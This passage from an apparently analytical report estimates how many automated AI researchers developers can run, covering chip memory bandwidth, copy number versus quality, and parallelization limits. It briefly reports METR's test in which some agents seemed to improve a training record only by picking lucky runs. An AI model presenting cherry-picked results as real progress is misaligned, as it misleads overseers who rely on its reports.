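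Eth and Davidson illustrate the process with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, efficiency doubles, so the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and growth slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. If each doubling instead takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second takes 1.5 months and the third about 1.1, so growth speeds up.

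However, a developer may not want more copies. Eth and Davidson observe that companies usually get more excited about a more capable model than about a cheaper version of the old one. A developer that spends its efficiency gains on a larger model might run no more copies than before, but each would be better. For simplicity, Forethought counts any improvement as a doubling of software if it helps research as much as doubling the number of copies would.

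Most of the uncertainty in these counts disappears when comparing developers. If two developers use the same model and software, *A* and *c* cancel out, and the ratio of their AI researchers equals the ratio of the chips running them, however much *A* grows. If OpenAI and SpaceXAI had each used 5% of their chip stocks at the end of 2025 to run AI researchers, OpenAI would have had about 2.8 times as many, whether a day's research takes 400,000 tokens or 40 million.

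The ratio changes if one developer has better software. If SpaceXAI's software were six months behind and efficiency doubled every six months, OpenAI would have about 5.7 times as many researchers until SpaceXAI caught up. The absolute number matters too, because a developer that can run only a thousand researchers probably gains more from tripling them than one that can already run a million.

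## Which chip specification limits the number of copies?

H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic speed, so two developers with the same number of them may be able to run very different numbers of AI researchers. The measure works well for training, which keeps a chip's arithmetic units busy. But when a model writes text, those units are idle most of the time while data arrives from memory. The number of copies therefore depends heavily on the chip's memory capacity and how fast it can read from that memory.

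### Reading and writing

A language model handles a request in two stages, prefill and decode. In prefill it reads the prompt, which for a research agent may contain instructions, code and the results of earlier experiments. This text already exists, so the chip can process thousands of tokens at once and use each weight thousands of times per fetch from memory. The chip's arithmetic speed therefore usually limits how fast prefill runs.

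In decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the previous one, so the chip has to fetch the weights again at every step. It also has to fetch the KV cache, which stores intermediate results (keys and values) for all the earlier text so that the model doesn't have to process that text again. Each step therefore moves a lot of data but does little arithmetic with it. *FengHuang* (2025) reports that decode in the model Qwen3 moves roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as prefill.

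A standard formula called the roofline model describes the limit, as the survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains:

operations per second = the smaller of (peak arithmetic) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Memory bandwidth is how much data a chip can read from its memory per second. An H100 can do almost 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second but can read only 3.35 trillion bytes in that time, so it must do about 590 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units fully used. An 8-bit weight takes up one byte, and a copy uses it for two operations per token. A chip running only one copy would therefore use about 0.3% of its arithmetic capacity.

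### Sharing the weights

Developers get around this by serving many copies together. The chip fetches each weight once and uses it for the next token of every copy. The number of copies it serves this way is called the batch size.

Epoch AI worked through an example with Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights, on an Nvidia GB200 rack, which links 72 chips. At half a byte per weight, the weights take 500 GB, and the rack can read 576 TB per second. With one copy, reading the weights takes 0.87 milliseconds, so the copy could write about 1,150 tokens per second at best. With 870 copies that each have 8,500 tokens of context, the caches add about 240 GB, and reading the weights and caches takes 1.3 milliseconds. Each copy is a third slower, but the rack writes almost 600 times as many tokens.

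There is little to gain beyond that point. If each copy reads 8,000 new tokens for every 1,000 it writes, arithmetic becomes the limit at around 870 copies, and a larger batch only makes each copy slower. Even without the reading, arithmetic matters more in large batches, as *SPAD* (2025) also found in simulations of an H100. Real racks are slower than this example. Epoch AI fitted its model to test runs and found that chips reached only about 30% of their peak bandwidth and that each step had a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds.

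Memory capacity can limit the batch sooner than arithmetic does. The weights take up a fixed amount of memory and the caches must fit in the rest, so a little more memory can make room for many more copies. Nvidia's B300 has the same bandwidth as its B200 but about 50% more memory. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a benchmark that replays real coding sessions, compared the two chips running DeepSeek V4 Pro. The B300s had room for about 43 million tokens of cached context, and the B200s for 22 million. With 384 sessions running at once, the B300s held 91% of the context they needed in their own fast memory, while the B200s held only 73% with about half as many sessions.

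Links between chips matter too, because a large model has to run on several chips that exchange intermediate results at every step. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, does not fit on one server of B200s. Spreading a model over more chips gives each copy more bandwidth, but the extra communication takes time.

### The AI 2027 calculation

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, describes how automated AI research might unfold. A supplement to it, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), estimates the size of an AI research workforce from chip memory instead of arithmetic speed. Dean imagines a chip that a leading developer might build for running models in 2027. It has the arithmetic speed of 100 H100s, the memory bandwidth of 200 (720 TB per second) and 17.8 TB of memory. The developer uses 1,000 of these chips to run a model with 10 trillion weights.

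To get as many copies as possible, the developer puts the whole model on every chip:

1. At half a byte per weight, the weights take up 5 TB and leave 12.8 TB.
2. Dean sets aside 1.8 TB for other purposes, which leaves 11 TB for caches.
3. Each copy has 20,000 tokens of context. Dean calculates that 440 copies fit, which allows 25 GB for each cache.
4. With 440 copies on each of 1,000 chips, the developer has 440,000 copies.
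5. For every token, a chip reads the weights and all the caches, 16 TB in total. At 720 TB per second, it can do this 45 times per second, so each copy writes 45 tokens per second.

To get fast copies, the developer spreads each model over ten chips and runs only ten copies of it:

1. The 1,000 chips form 100 groups. With ten copies each, they run 1,000 copies.
2. The weights and ten caches come to about 5.3 TB.
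3. Ten chips together read 7,200 TB per second, so each copy writes about 1,350 tokens per second.

Each copy is now 30 times as fast, but the developer has only one copy for every 440 it had before. Total output falls from about 20 million tokens per second to 1.35 million. The fast arrangement runs fewer copies because only ten share each pass through the weights, compared with 440 in the slow one. A developer would accept this loss only if speed matters far more to research than the number of copies.

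Most of Dean's forecast lies between these extremes. For early 2027, Dean forecasts 300,000 copies writing 230 tokens per second on 4,000 chips. The same method gives this result if each model runs on four chips and serves 300 copies.

The 440,000 copies depend on a cache much smaller than the one Dean describes. A model with 250 layers that stores a key and a value of 50,000 numbers each for each token in each layer would need about 250 GB for 20,000 tokens, even at half a byte per number. Only 44 copies would fit on a chip. But a tenfold compression seems achievable, because Kimi K2.6 stores only about 35 KB per token, while Dean's calculation uses 1.25 MB per token for a model with ten times as many weights.

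The speeds are harder to defend. Epoch AI found that current racks achieve 30% of peak bandwidth. At that level, the 440,000 copies would each write about 14 tokens per second, or roughly ten words, which matches Dean's figure for human thinking speed. They would also need almost all of the projected chip's peak arithmetic, about 400 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, which Dean does not check. For the fast copies, a delay of 5 milliseconds per step would alone limit them to 200 steps per second. Their speed could roughly triple if a small model drafted several tokens for the large one to check in a single step, but 1,350 tokens per second would still require much faster links.

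Dean also gives two totals for the end of 2027. In the summary, the leading company runs about 1 million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, or 500 words per second. In the detailed table, it runs 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second, which is about 330 words, or 33 times human speed. Multiplying copies by speed makes the summary's workforce 2.5 times as large as the table's, although both use 6% of the company's compute. The table's numbers are safer to use because the table also gives the number of chips and the size of the model.

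### Sparse models, long contexts and waiting agents

Models and agents have changed since Dean made this forecast, mostly in ways that make memory more important. The largest open models are now sparse, meaning they use only a small part of their weights for any one token. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 49 billion of its roughly 1.6 trillion weights per token, so it needs about 3% of the arithmetic of a dense model of the same size, which would use all its weights. But the memory still has to hold every weight, and a large batch needs nearly all of them at each step because different tokens use different weights. *ThAME* (2026) describes how fetching these weights can use up the memory bandwidth while the arithmetic units sit idle. Keeping those units busy takes about 33 times as many copies as it would with the dense model.

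Agents also work with much longer texts than the 20,000 tokens Dean assumed. In the sessions that Quilici and colleagues replayed with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median step had 88,000 tokens of input, and a tenth had more than 272,000. Epoch AI estimates that all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens per second with 8,000-token prompts, but 500 million with 128,000-token prompts.

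That fortyfold drop overstates the problem for agents, because Epoch AI assumes that the chips process every prompt from the beginning. An agent mostly adds to the same conversation, so the chips can reuse more than 95% of the text from the cache. But caches take up fast memory, and when it is full, operators move them to a server's ordinary memory or to solid-state drives, and getting them back takes time. On Nvidia's older H200, this delay made response times unreasonably long as the number of users grew.

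Agents spend some of their time waiting for tests, file searches or other agents to finish. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes sessions in which a parent agent waits for its child conversations. An automated AI researcher might wait hours for an experiment. A waiting agent needs no arithmetic or bandwidth, but its cache takes up memory until the operator moves or deletes it. If agents spent half their time waiting, the same bandwidth could serve twice as many of them, provided there was room for twice as many caches.

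Agents' tools run on ordinary processors (CPUs), which do not count towards H100-equivalents. Roach (2026) writes in *Our first step at defining a CPU benchmark for agentic AI* that CPUs have become much more prominent as agents have spread. If a developer has plenty of AI chips but too few CPUs, its agents could spend their time waiting for programs to run.

### Comparing chips

Most AI chips can do far more arithmetic than generating text requires, because their designers started from the needs of training. As of January 2026, no company had designed a GPU or a Google TPU solely for running language models, according to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026). The balance between arithmetic and memory still varies widely across chips.

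Nvidia made the H20 for the Chinese market, keeping its computing power low enough to comply with American export rules. Huawei's Ascend 950 comes in two versions, the 950PR for reading prompts and the 950DT for writing and training. The WSE-3, from the American company Cerebras, is a single processor the size of a silicon wafer. The table's memory figures for the H100 and H200 come from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, those for the Huawei chips from Epoch AI's study of Huawei's plans, and those for the WSE-3 from Dean.

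| Chip | Arithmetic (H100 = 1) | Memory bandwidth, TB per second | Memory, GB | Bandwidth per H100-equivalent, TB per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 3.35 | 80 | 3.4 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1 | 4.8 | 141 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 4.0 | 96 | 27 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2.5 | 8 | 288 | 3.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 0.5 | 1.6 | 128 | 3.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 0.5 | 4 | 144 | 8 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | about 125, as advertised | 21,000 | 44 | about 170 |

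The think tank IFP notes that the H100 and H200 contain the same processor and differ only in memory. Huawei's 950DT has the same arithmetic speed as the other version of the chip but 2.5 times the memory bandwidth. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but slightly more memory bandwidth.

The wafer-scale chip is fast because its memory is on the processor itself, but little memory fits there. Kimi K2.6's weights alone would fill 12 of these chips, which would cost $24 million to $36 million at Dean's prices. Two B300s could hold the same weights for about $80,000. Wafer-scale chips therefore suit a developer that wants a few very fast copies.

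No single specification can rank these chips. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposes an index that includes arithmetic, memory and the links between chips. Huawei does better on links than on the chips themselves. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's racks.

### A follower with more bandwidth than arithmetic

Suppose a leader has 100,000 H100s and a follower has 100,000 H20s. The follower has only 15,000 H100-equivalents, so one might expect its workforce to be 15% as large as the leader's.

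Suppose both chips run DeepSeek V4 Pro with one byte per weight. In each step, an agent reads 4,400 new tokens (5% of the median input in the AgentX sessions) and writes 413, the median output. That takes about 470 trillion operations, which an H100 can do in 0.24 seconds and an H20 in 1.6 seconds. Writing 413 tokens also takes 413 passes through the weights, but each pass serves every agent in the batch. Chips can process prompts for some agents while they fetch weights for others, so the slower of the two processes limits the speed.

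| Agents sharing one set of weights | H100 time per agent's step | H20 time per agent's step | Follower's workforce, relative to the leader's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 seconds (bandwidth) | 1.7 seconds (bandwidth) | 1.2 |
| 300 | 0.7 seconds (bandwidth) | 1.6 seconds (arithmetic) | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.24 seconds (arithmetic) | 1.6 seconds (arithmetic) | 0.15 |

The follower has a larger workforce than the leader when batches are small, but comparing the two by H100-equivalents is accurate when batches are very large. The calculation uses peak figures. Real chips fall further short of their peak bandwidth than of their peak arithmetic speed, and accounting for this would help the follower. The calculation also leaves out the work of looking back over the cached text, which varies a lot between models.

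The result depends on whether the leader has enough memory to run large batches. Quilici and colleagues found that H200s could serve DeepSeek V4 Pro to only a few users at once because they lacked memory, and H100s have even less. A leader with B300s could do much better. If 384 agents shared the weights, as in the AgentX test, the follower's workforce would be about 13% the size of the workforce of a leader with the same number of B300s. That is still twice the 6% estimated from H100-equivalents.

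Chinese developers are the most likely to be in the follower's position. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, a dollar buys the same bandwidth from either company, but 3.4 times as much arithmetic from Nvidia. The Chinese developer MiniMax says its M4 model writes 1,589 tokens per second on each 950DT, matching rival models on Nvidia's GB300 (Downing 2026, *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals*). The comparison is only weak evidence about the chips, because the models differ. MiniMax also moved the cache to solid-state drives, which is one way to cope with too little fast memory.

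Huawei lacks fast memory. Epoch AI reports that AI chips used more than 90% of the world's production of high-bandwidth memory in 2025, and that prices jumped in early 2026. Export controls restrict Huawei's supply further. Of the 1.5 million AI chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, half are 950PRs with slower memory, and only about 320,000 are 950DTs. The rest are older 910Cs, which read memory at 3.2 TB per second according to TrendForce (2025).

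Together, these Huawei chips would supply about 3.9 million TB per second of memory bandwidth. Nvidia's expected 5.9 million chips would supply at least 47 million if their average bandwidth at least matched the B300's. Huawei's output is thus up to 8% of Nvidia's measured by bandwidth, compared with less than 4% measured by arithmetic. Nvidia's customers could still run far more copies.

A follower with enough bandwidth still lacks arithmetic capacity for experiments. Training processes many tokens in parallel, much like reading a prompt, so its speed depends mainly on arithmetic. An experiment that takes 1,000 H100s a day would take 1,000 H20s almost a week. Bandwidth helps more with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many practice answers and learns from the good ones. For most other experiments, the follower in the example would have about 15% of the leader's capacity, even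 if it had more AI researchers to propose them.

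## Are a few strong researchers better than many weak ones?

A developer with a fixed stock of chips still has to decide what kind of AI researcher to run on it. The same chips can run many copies of a small model, fewer copies of a large one, or fewer still that think for longer or write faster. The developer is trading three things against one another:

- *Number* is how many copies work at the same time.
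- *Speed* is how quickly one copy gets through steps that have to follow one another.
- *Quality* is what a copy achieves in a given number of steps, including which problems it can solve at all, how reliably it solves them and how well it chooses what to try.

A laboratory with enough chips to run about 1.1 million automated researchers could run only about 110,000 if the model were ten times as large. Running each copy faster would also reduce the number.

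A developer can also improve the quality of each copy's work by letting it think for longer. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports results for one recent model on narrow cybersecurity tasks. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person about 40 minutes. With 50 million tokens, it reached the same success rate on tasks that take about four hours. The same computation could therefore be used for twenty attempts at 2.5 million tokens each or one attempt at 50 million.

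Which is better depends on the work. Twenty attempts may be best for finding a bug that a test will confirm. But if the model has poor judgment, they help much less in deciding which of several month-long experiments should get the chips.

### Buying success with more attempts

If one attempt solves a problem with probability *p*, and attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

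1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The expected cost of a success is the cost of one attempt divided by *p*, the probability that an attempt succeeds. METR (2026) includes this measure in a July survey of ways to measure agents' ability. A small model that costs a tenth as much per attempt as a large one costs less per success if it succeeds more than a tenth as often. But the small model must have some chance of solving the problem, and the developer must be able to recognise the solution.

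In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) tested both conditions on tasks that an agent does by typing commands, such as repairing software or configuring a server. They compared Qwen3.5-9B, which is small enough to run on a consumer device, with GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open models on such tasks.

| Method | Easier set, tasks solved | Harder set, tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model, one attempt | 72.8% | 62.3% |
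| Small model, one attempt | 42.0% | 21.6% |
| Small model, 32 attempts, perfect selection | 85.0% | 56.2% |
| Small model, 32 attempts, small model selects | 54.2% | 35.8% |
| Small model, 32 attempts, strong model selects | 64.6% | 44.0% |

With perfect selection, 32 weak attempts beat one strong attempt on the easier set and came close on the harder one. When the small model had to pick its own best attempt, it lost badly on both. On one task, only one of its 32 attempts succeeded, but it judged 31 to be successes. The models judged attempts from the written record alone, so letting them run their own tests might narrow the gap.

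There were some tasks the small model could not solve. If every task on the easier set had a 42% chance of success on each attempt, 32 attempts would solve practically all of them, but the model left 15% of the tasks unsolved. On the harder set, it left 44% unsolved.

Repeated attempts work better when a reliable score can identify the best one. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), agents built programs that predict late flights. The larger of two models was better on average, but the smaller one scored higher 28% of the time when each ran once. If both models' scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread, the best of three runs on the smaller model would roughly match one run on the larger. On the 500 problems in *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026), a small reasoning model did about as well as a larger one in a fifth of the running time. But a weaker model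 with 70 billion parameters solved only 91% of the problems, even with 30 attempts at each.

Developers face a similar choice between one long attempt and several short ones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) split a fixed number of tokens into ten attempts and counted a problem as solved if any attempt solved it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, this raised the average score from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, where each problem takes more work, the average rose only from 63% to 65%, and the newest models did worse than with one long attempt. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) found that separate attempts beat an agent revising its own work on programming puzzles, because the agent often spent its budget on fixes that didn't help.

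Repeated attempts help less on long projects. AISI has a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so ten attempts with 3 million tokens each would presumably all have failed.

McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, while savings in tokens were uneven. METR likewise notes that new models reach some scores that earlier ones could hardly have reached at any price. So running more copies of an old model may not always replace a new one, as it could if newer models only did the same work more cheaply.

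METR's experiment with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, comes closest to real AI research. METR (2026) had agents try to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains vanished when METR measured their final programs again, because the agents had only picked lucky runs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but people were better value for budgets above a threshold of at most about $3,000.

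METR explains this limit by comparing research to picking apples. An agent can pick only the apples it can reach, and if it runs a second time, the low branches are already bare. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so most of what the weaker models wasted was compute for experiments.

Weaker models may also run out of new ideas sooner. In *General-purpose LLMs as Constrained Crystal Composition Generators* (2026), the small model GPT-5.4-mini proposed thousands of chemical compositions. After roughly 3,300 to 4,500 proposals, its repeats outnumbered its promising new ones, and a larger model did clearly better. This is weaker evidence about separate copies, because part of the difficulty was keeping track of one long list.

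### Choosing what to test

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a similar pattern inside AI companies. When progress was easy to check, agents completed projects that would take experts days or weeks, but they did much worse when the work needed strategic judgment.

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) measured one part of that judgment. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments for each, once as a single researcher and once as a team. Separate agents ran the experiments, so that poor coding would not count against a model with good ideas. AI judges rated about three in five of the larger models' experiments as sound, valuable and new, compared with about one in five of the smaller models'.

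The smaller models were not much cheaper. Working alone, GPT-6 Luna cost $9 for a set of five proposals and the larger GPT-6.1 Sol cost $10, but Sol produced about four times as many worthwhile experiments. Teams cost $24 per set on average, compared with $15 for single researchers, and were not clearly better overall. GPT-6 Luna may be an exception, since its worthwhile proposals rose from 0.7 to 2 in five when it worked as a team.

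Even the larger models were not good at ranking their own ideas. The experiments that the models ranked first beat a random pick, but Kanke found no evidence that they beat the ones the models wrote down first. According to *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), models can pick the better of two machine-learning solutions more often than chance, but far from perfectly.

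Choosing experiments well gets more research out of the same chips. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) added a model that chooses which of an agent's proposals to run in full. The agent's average score on a research benchmark rose from 0.684 to 0.711, and to 0.729 when the selecting model could also run small pilot experiments. These gains are modest, but choosing well could matter more when a single experiment takes thousands of chips for weeks.

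### Three imaginary companies

None of these experiments shows what would happen if number, speed and quality all improved greatly at once. In 2025, Greenblatt approached that question with a thought experiment about three companies:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality | Median employee of a leading AI company | Similar to leading companies today, after rapid hiring | World's 100 best |
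| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute, H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp represents one calendar year at a company whose AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people. Each researcher does 50 years of work at human speed in that year, so for each of those 50 years, the company's 10 million chips provide only as much computing as 200,000 chips would in a calendar year.

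Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large. It again multiplies the working time by 50, the researchers are better, and the workforce is 50 times larger, compared with five times larger in the first step. So unless human researchers today are near a point where extra labour stops helping, AutomatedCorp's software should progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp's. Greenblatt's best guess is about 20 times as fast.

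The argument depends on how badly SlowCorp would do, and nobody has seen such a company. One objection is that large training runs now take longer than a week, so SlowCorp would fail for reasons largely unrelated to its researchers. A company that had always worked under these conditions would have learned to spread training over far more chips and to automate more of its testing. It would lose less, implying a smaller gain for AutomatedCorp.

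The analogy also assumes that a company can shorten experiments by using more chips. Suppose an experiment takes a day on 1,000 chips. Researchers who work 50 times as fast would experience that as a 50-day wait. To make it feel like one day, the company would have to finish it in about half an hour on 50,000 chips. Some experiments can be split across more chips, but many cannot, because training proceeds step by step.

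Copies working in parallel also duplicate effort. If their value grows only with their number to the power 0.4, which is a harsh assumption, having 50 times as many workers is worth about as much as making the original workers five times as fast. Most of AutomatedCorp's advantage would then come from speed and quality. The copies also need chips. Greenblatt assumes that each copy needs a fifth of an H100 to think at human speed, so 200,000 copies at 50 times that speed would need up to 2 million H100s, more than OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

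Because of these problems, an estimate of ten times faster progress is easier to defend than one of 20 times. Forethought estimates that 30 times as many copies at 30 times the speed would make progress about 15 times faster. That falls between the two, but it also depends heavily on judgment.

### Cheaper researchers and more capable ones

In the standard economic model of research, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

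Tadepalli instead divides research into many necessary tasks, as Davidson did in 2023, and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of the tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work a given amount of compute supplies on those tasks, so improving it is like adding copies. If there are *L* human researchers, AI labour worth *X* researchers, and a share α of tasks that AI can do, research output is

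[α^(1/σ) × *X*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) × *L*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which says how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. The formula applies as long as there is enough AI labour to cover the automated tasks. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, research output compares with that of the human staff alone as follows:

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour worth 10 times the human staff | AI labour worth 100 times the human staff |
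|---|---|---|
| Half | 4.3 times | 5.5 times |
| Nine tenths | 11 times | 68 times |

When AI can do only half the tasks, having ten times as many copies raises research output by just 27%. A developer with a tenth of its rival's AI labour would get twice as much research done as the rival if its AI could do nine tenths of the tasks and the rival's could do only half. But the number of copies still matters, because in this mathematical model output can never exceed that of *L* + *X* researchers, however capable the AI.

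Tadepalli then asks whether progress could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. For that, each doubling of cumulative research would have to more than double both efficiency, as in the software feedback loop, and the ceiling that the remaining human tasks place on output. Tadepalli's central estimate is that efficiency doubles 1.07 times for each doubling of research, which barely meets the first condition.

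For capability, the estimate uses METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete half the time. This length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work. Excluding the part of this growth that came from more training compute, the result is 3.45 doublings. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations with uncertain inputs, and efficiency was the tighter limit in 80%.

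Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not a probability, since estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. The tighter limit still matters for the chip argument, because extra chips raise *X* just as better efficiency does. The model leaves out experiment compute. It also treats better-than-human judgment about research directions as ordinary efficiency, so within each task many adequate copies can still replace one excellent researcher.

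### What a better model is worth

Davidson has tried to express researcher quality as a change in the pace of research. In Forethought's forecasts, Davidson implicitly assumed that training with ten times as much effective compute makes research about four times as fast with the same number of copies. The method uses data on how much a small improvement in capability raises productivity today to estimate how many extra researchers would have the same effect. For example, if making researchers one standard deviation better has the same effect as tripling their number, and tripling their number makes research 1.5 times as fast, then each standard deviation of improvement multiplies the pace by 1.5.

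A later calculation by Davidson gave 2.2 times instead of four. It combined Greenblatt's estimate of how much effective compute it takes to move a model up the human range with the AI 2027 team's survey on replacing median researchers with top experts. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates a gain of about 1.2 standard deviations within a profession for each tenfold increase in effective compute, plus some extra copies and speed. Davidson concluded that the original figure might give quality too much weight. Both figures could be too low for models better than any person, because such a model might easily find ideas that no human could.

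Even on the lower figure, a better model speeds up research more than extra copies do. Suppose a model trained with ten times the effective compute needs three times as much computation per token, so the same chips run a third as many copies. In Forethought's model, that alone would make research about 1.4 times slower. With the better model, research would still be 1.6 times as fast overall on the lower figure and 2.9 times as fast on the higher one. But the developer first has to train the larger model, which is harder for a follower with few chips.

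### A follower with a third of the chips

Suppose a leader has three times as many chips as a follower, and both work through the same list of tasks. The leader can make three attempts at each task. The follower can make one attempt with the same model, or ten with a weaker model that needs a tenth as much compute. The success rates in the first two rows are invented, and those in the last row match the shares of worthwhile experiments that Kanke found.

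| Task (chance per attempt, strong and weak model) | Leader, strong model, 3 attempts | Follower, strong model, 1 attempt | Follower, weak model, 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, with a reliable test (70%, 50%) | 97% | 70% | 99.9% |
| Hard, with a reliable test (10%, 1%) | 27% | 10% | 10% |
| Choosing an experiment, with no test (60%, 20%) | 60% | 60% | 20% |

On routine tasks, the follower can make up for having fewer chips by making many attempts with a model that uses little compute, although the leader could do the same. On hard tasks, the follower does equally badly with either model. When there is no test, extra attempts don't help, so the leader would do better to use its chips on three times as many tasks. If the follower's weaker model took as much compute to run as the leader's, the follower would get only one attempt, and its success rates on the three kinds of task would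 be 50%, 1% and 20%.

The difference in quality matters more when the tasks are experiments. Say the leader has enough chips for 300 experiments a week and the follower has enough for 100. With equally good models, the leader runs 180 worthwhile experiments and the follower runs 60. If the follower's model is as weak as the smaller models in Kanke's test, it runs only 20, and a threefold gap in chips becomes a ninefold gap in worthwhile experiments. If the follower has the strong model and the leader has the weak one, both run 60.

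A ninefold gap in useful experiments is probably too large an estimate for real rivals, because Kanke compared large models with small ones. The four larger models came from two competing companies, and their ranking changed from paper to paper. Between developers with similarly good models, the gap would therefore stay close to the threefold gap in chips.

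## How much do extra copies add when they work at the same time?

A leader with three times as many copies as a follower gets three times as much research done only if its copies do different work and can combine their results. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) explains why research differs from manufacturing in this respect. A company with a second, identical factory can make twice as many goods, but a second research team that discovers the same algorithm as the first adds almost nothing.

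Even copies that avoid repeating each other's work lose time to coordination. They have to divide up the tasks, read about one another's results and merge their code. If every copy reads a report from every other copy in each round, ten copies read 90 reports between them, and a hundred copies read 9,900.

Some steps also have to wait for earlier ones. Suppose an improvement takes five rounds of experiments, each a week long, and each round's results determine what to try in the next. With ten times as many copies, a developer could test ten times as many variants per round, but the work would still take five weeks.

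### The parallelization exponent

Economic models usually combine these losses in one number, the parallelization exponent λ:

pace of progress ∝ (research input)^λ

Doubling the research input doubles the pace if λ is 1, and less than doubles it if λ is lower. In the model Whitfill and Wu use, research input includes both the researchers and the compute for their experiments. Greenblatt's formula has a λ of 1 because its exponents for labour and chips add to 1.

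| λ | Pace with nine times the research input | Leader's pace relative to a follower with a third of the input |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 times | 1.7 times |
| 0.75 | 5.2 times | 2.3 times |
| 0.8 | 5.8 times | 2.4 times |
| 1 | 9 times | 3 times |

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses an exponent of 0.75 for technology in the whole economy. Parrack's estimate for an American and a Chinese laboratory corresponds to an exponent of about 0.5.

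### Harder ideas are a separate problem

Good ideas also become harder to find over time, but this would happen even if one researcher worked alone. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a standard model that keeps the two effects apart. With *L* for research labour and *A* for software efficiency, it amounts to

growth rate of *A* ∝ *L*^λ ÷ *A*^β

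λ describes how the rate of progress changes with the number of researchers working at the same time, and β describes how much harder progress becomes as the technology improves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* sets β at 2.4. With its values, nine times as many researchers make technology grow 5.2 times as fast at first. But by the time the technology has doubled, the greater difficulty of further progress has cut the growth rate by a factor of 5.3, which cancels the whole gain.

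For two rivals with equally good software, the *A* term cancels out, so their relative pace depends only on λ. Historical growth rates, however, mostly reveal the ratio of λ to β. If software efficiency and research input both grow steadily, the ratio of their growth rates equals λ/β. The estimate of 1.2 doublings of software per doubling of research labour could mean that λ is 0.5 and β about 0.42, or that λ is 0.8 and β about 0.67. Nine times the research input would make progress 3 times as fast in the first case and 5.8 times as fast in the second. Forecasters use this ratio to judge whether progress will accelerate, but it is little help in estimating what a leader gains from extra copies.

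There is also no strong reason to expect λ to stay the same as the workforce grows, and Cunningham and colleagues do not assume it does. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a fast-growing population of AI researchers might first take on the tasks that are easiest to divide, leaving each new group with work that is harder to divide.

### Trammell's ceiling

Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, thinks the standard model is wrong for very large numbers of researchers. With any constant exponent above zero, enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. Even with an exponent of 0.5, a million times as many researchers would make progress a thousand times as fast.

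Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could double it in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, build them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them run many tests at once, but someone has to develop it first.

Trammell therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology, meaning the methods and tools for dividing research, coordinating it and putting the results back together. In simplified form:

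effective research input = the smaller of (available research input) and (the most that current parallelization technology can use)

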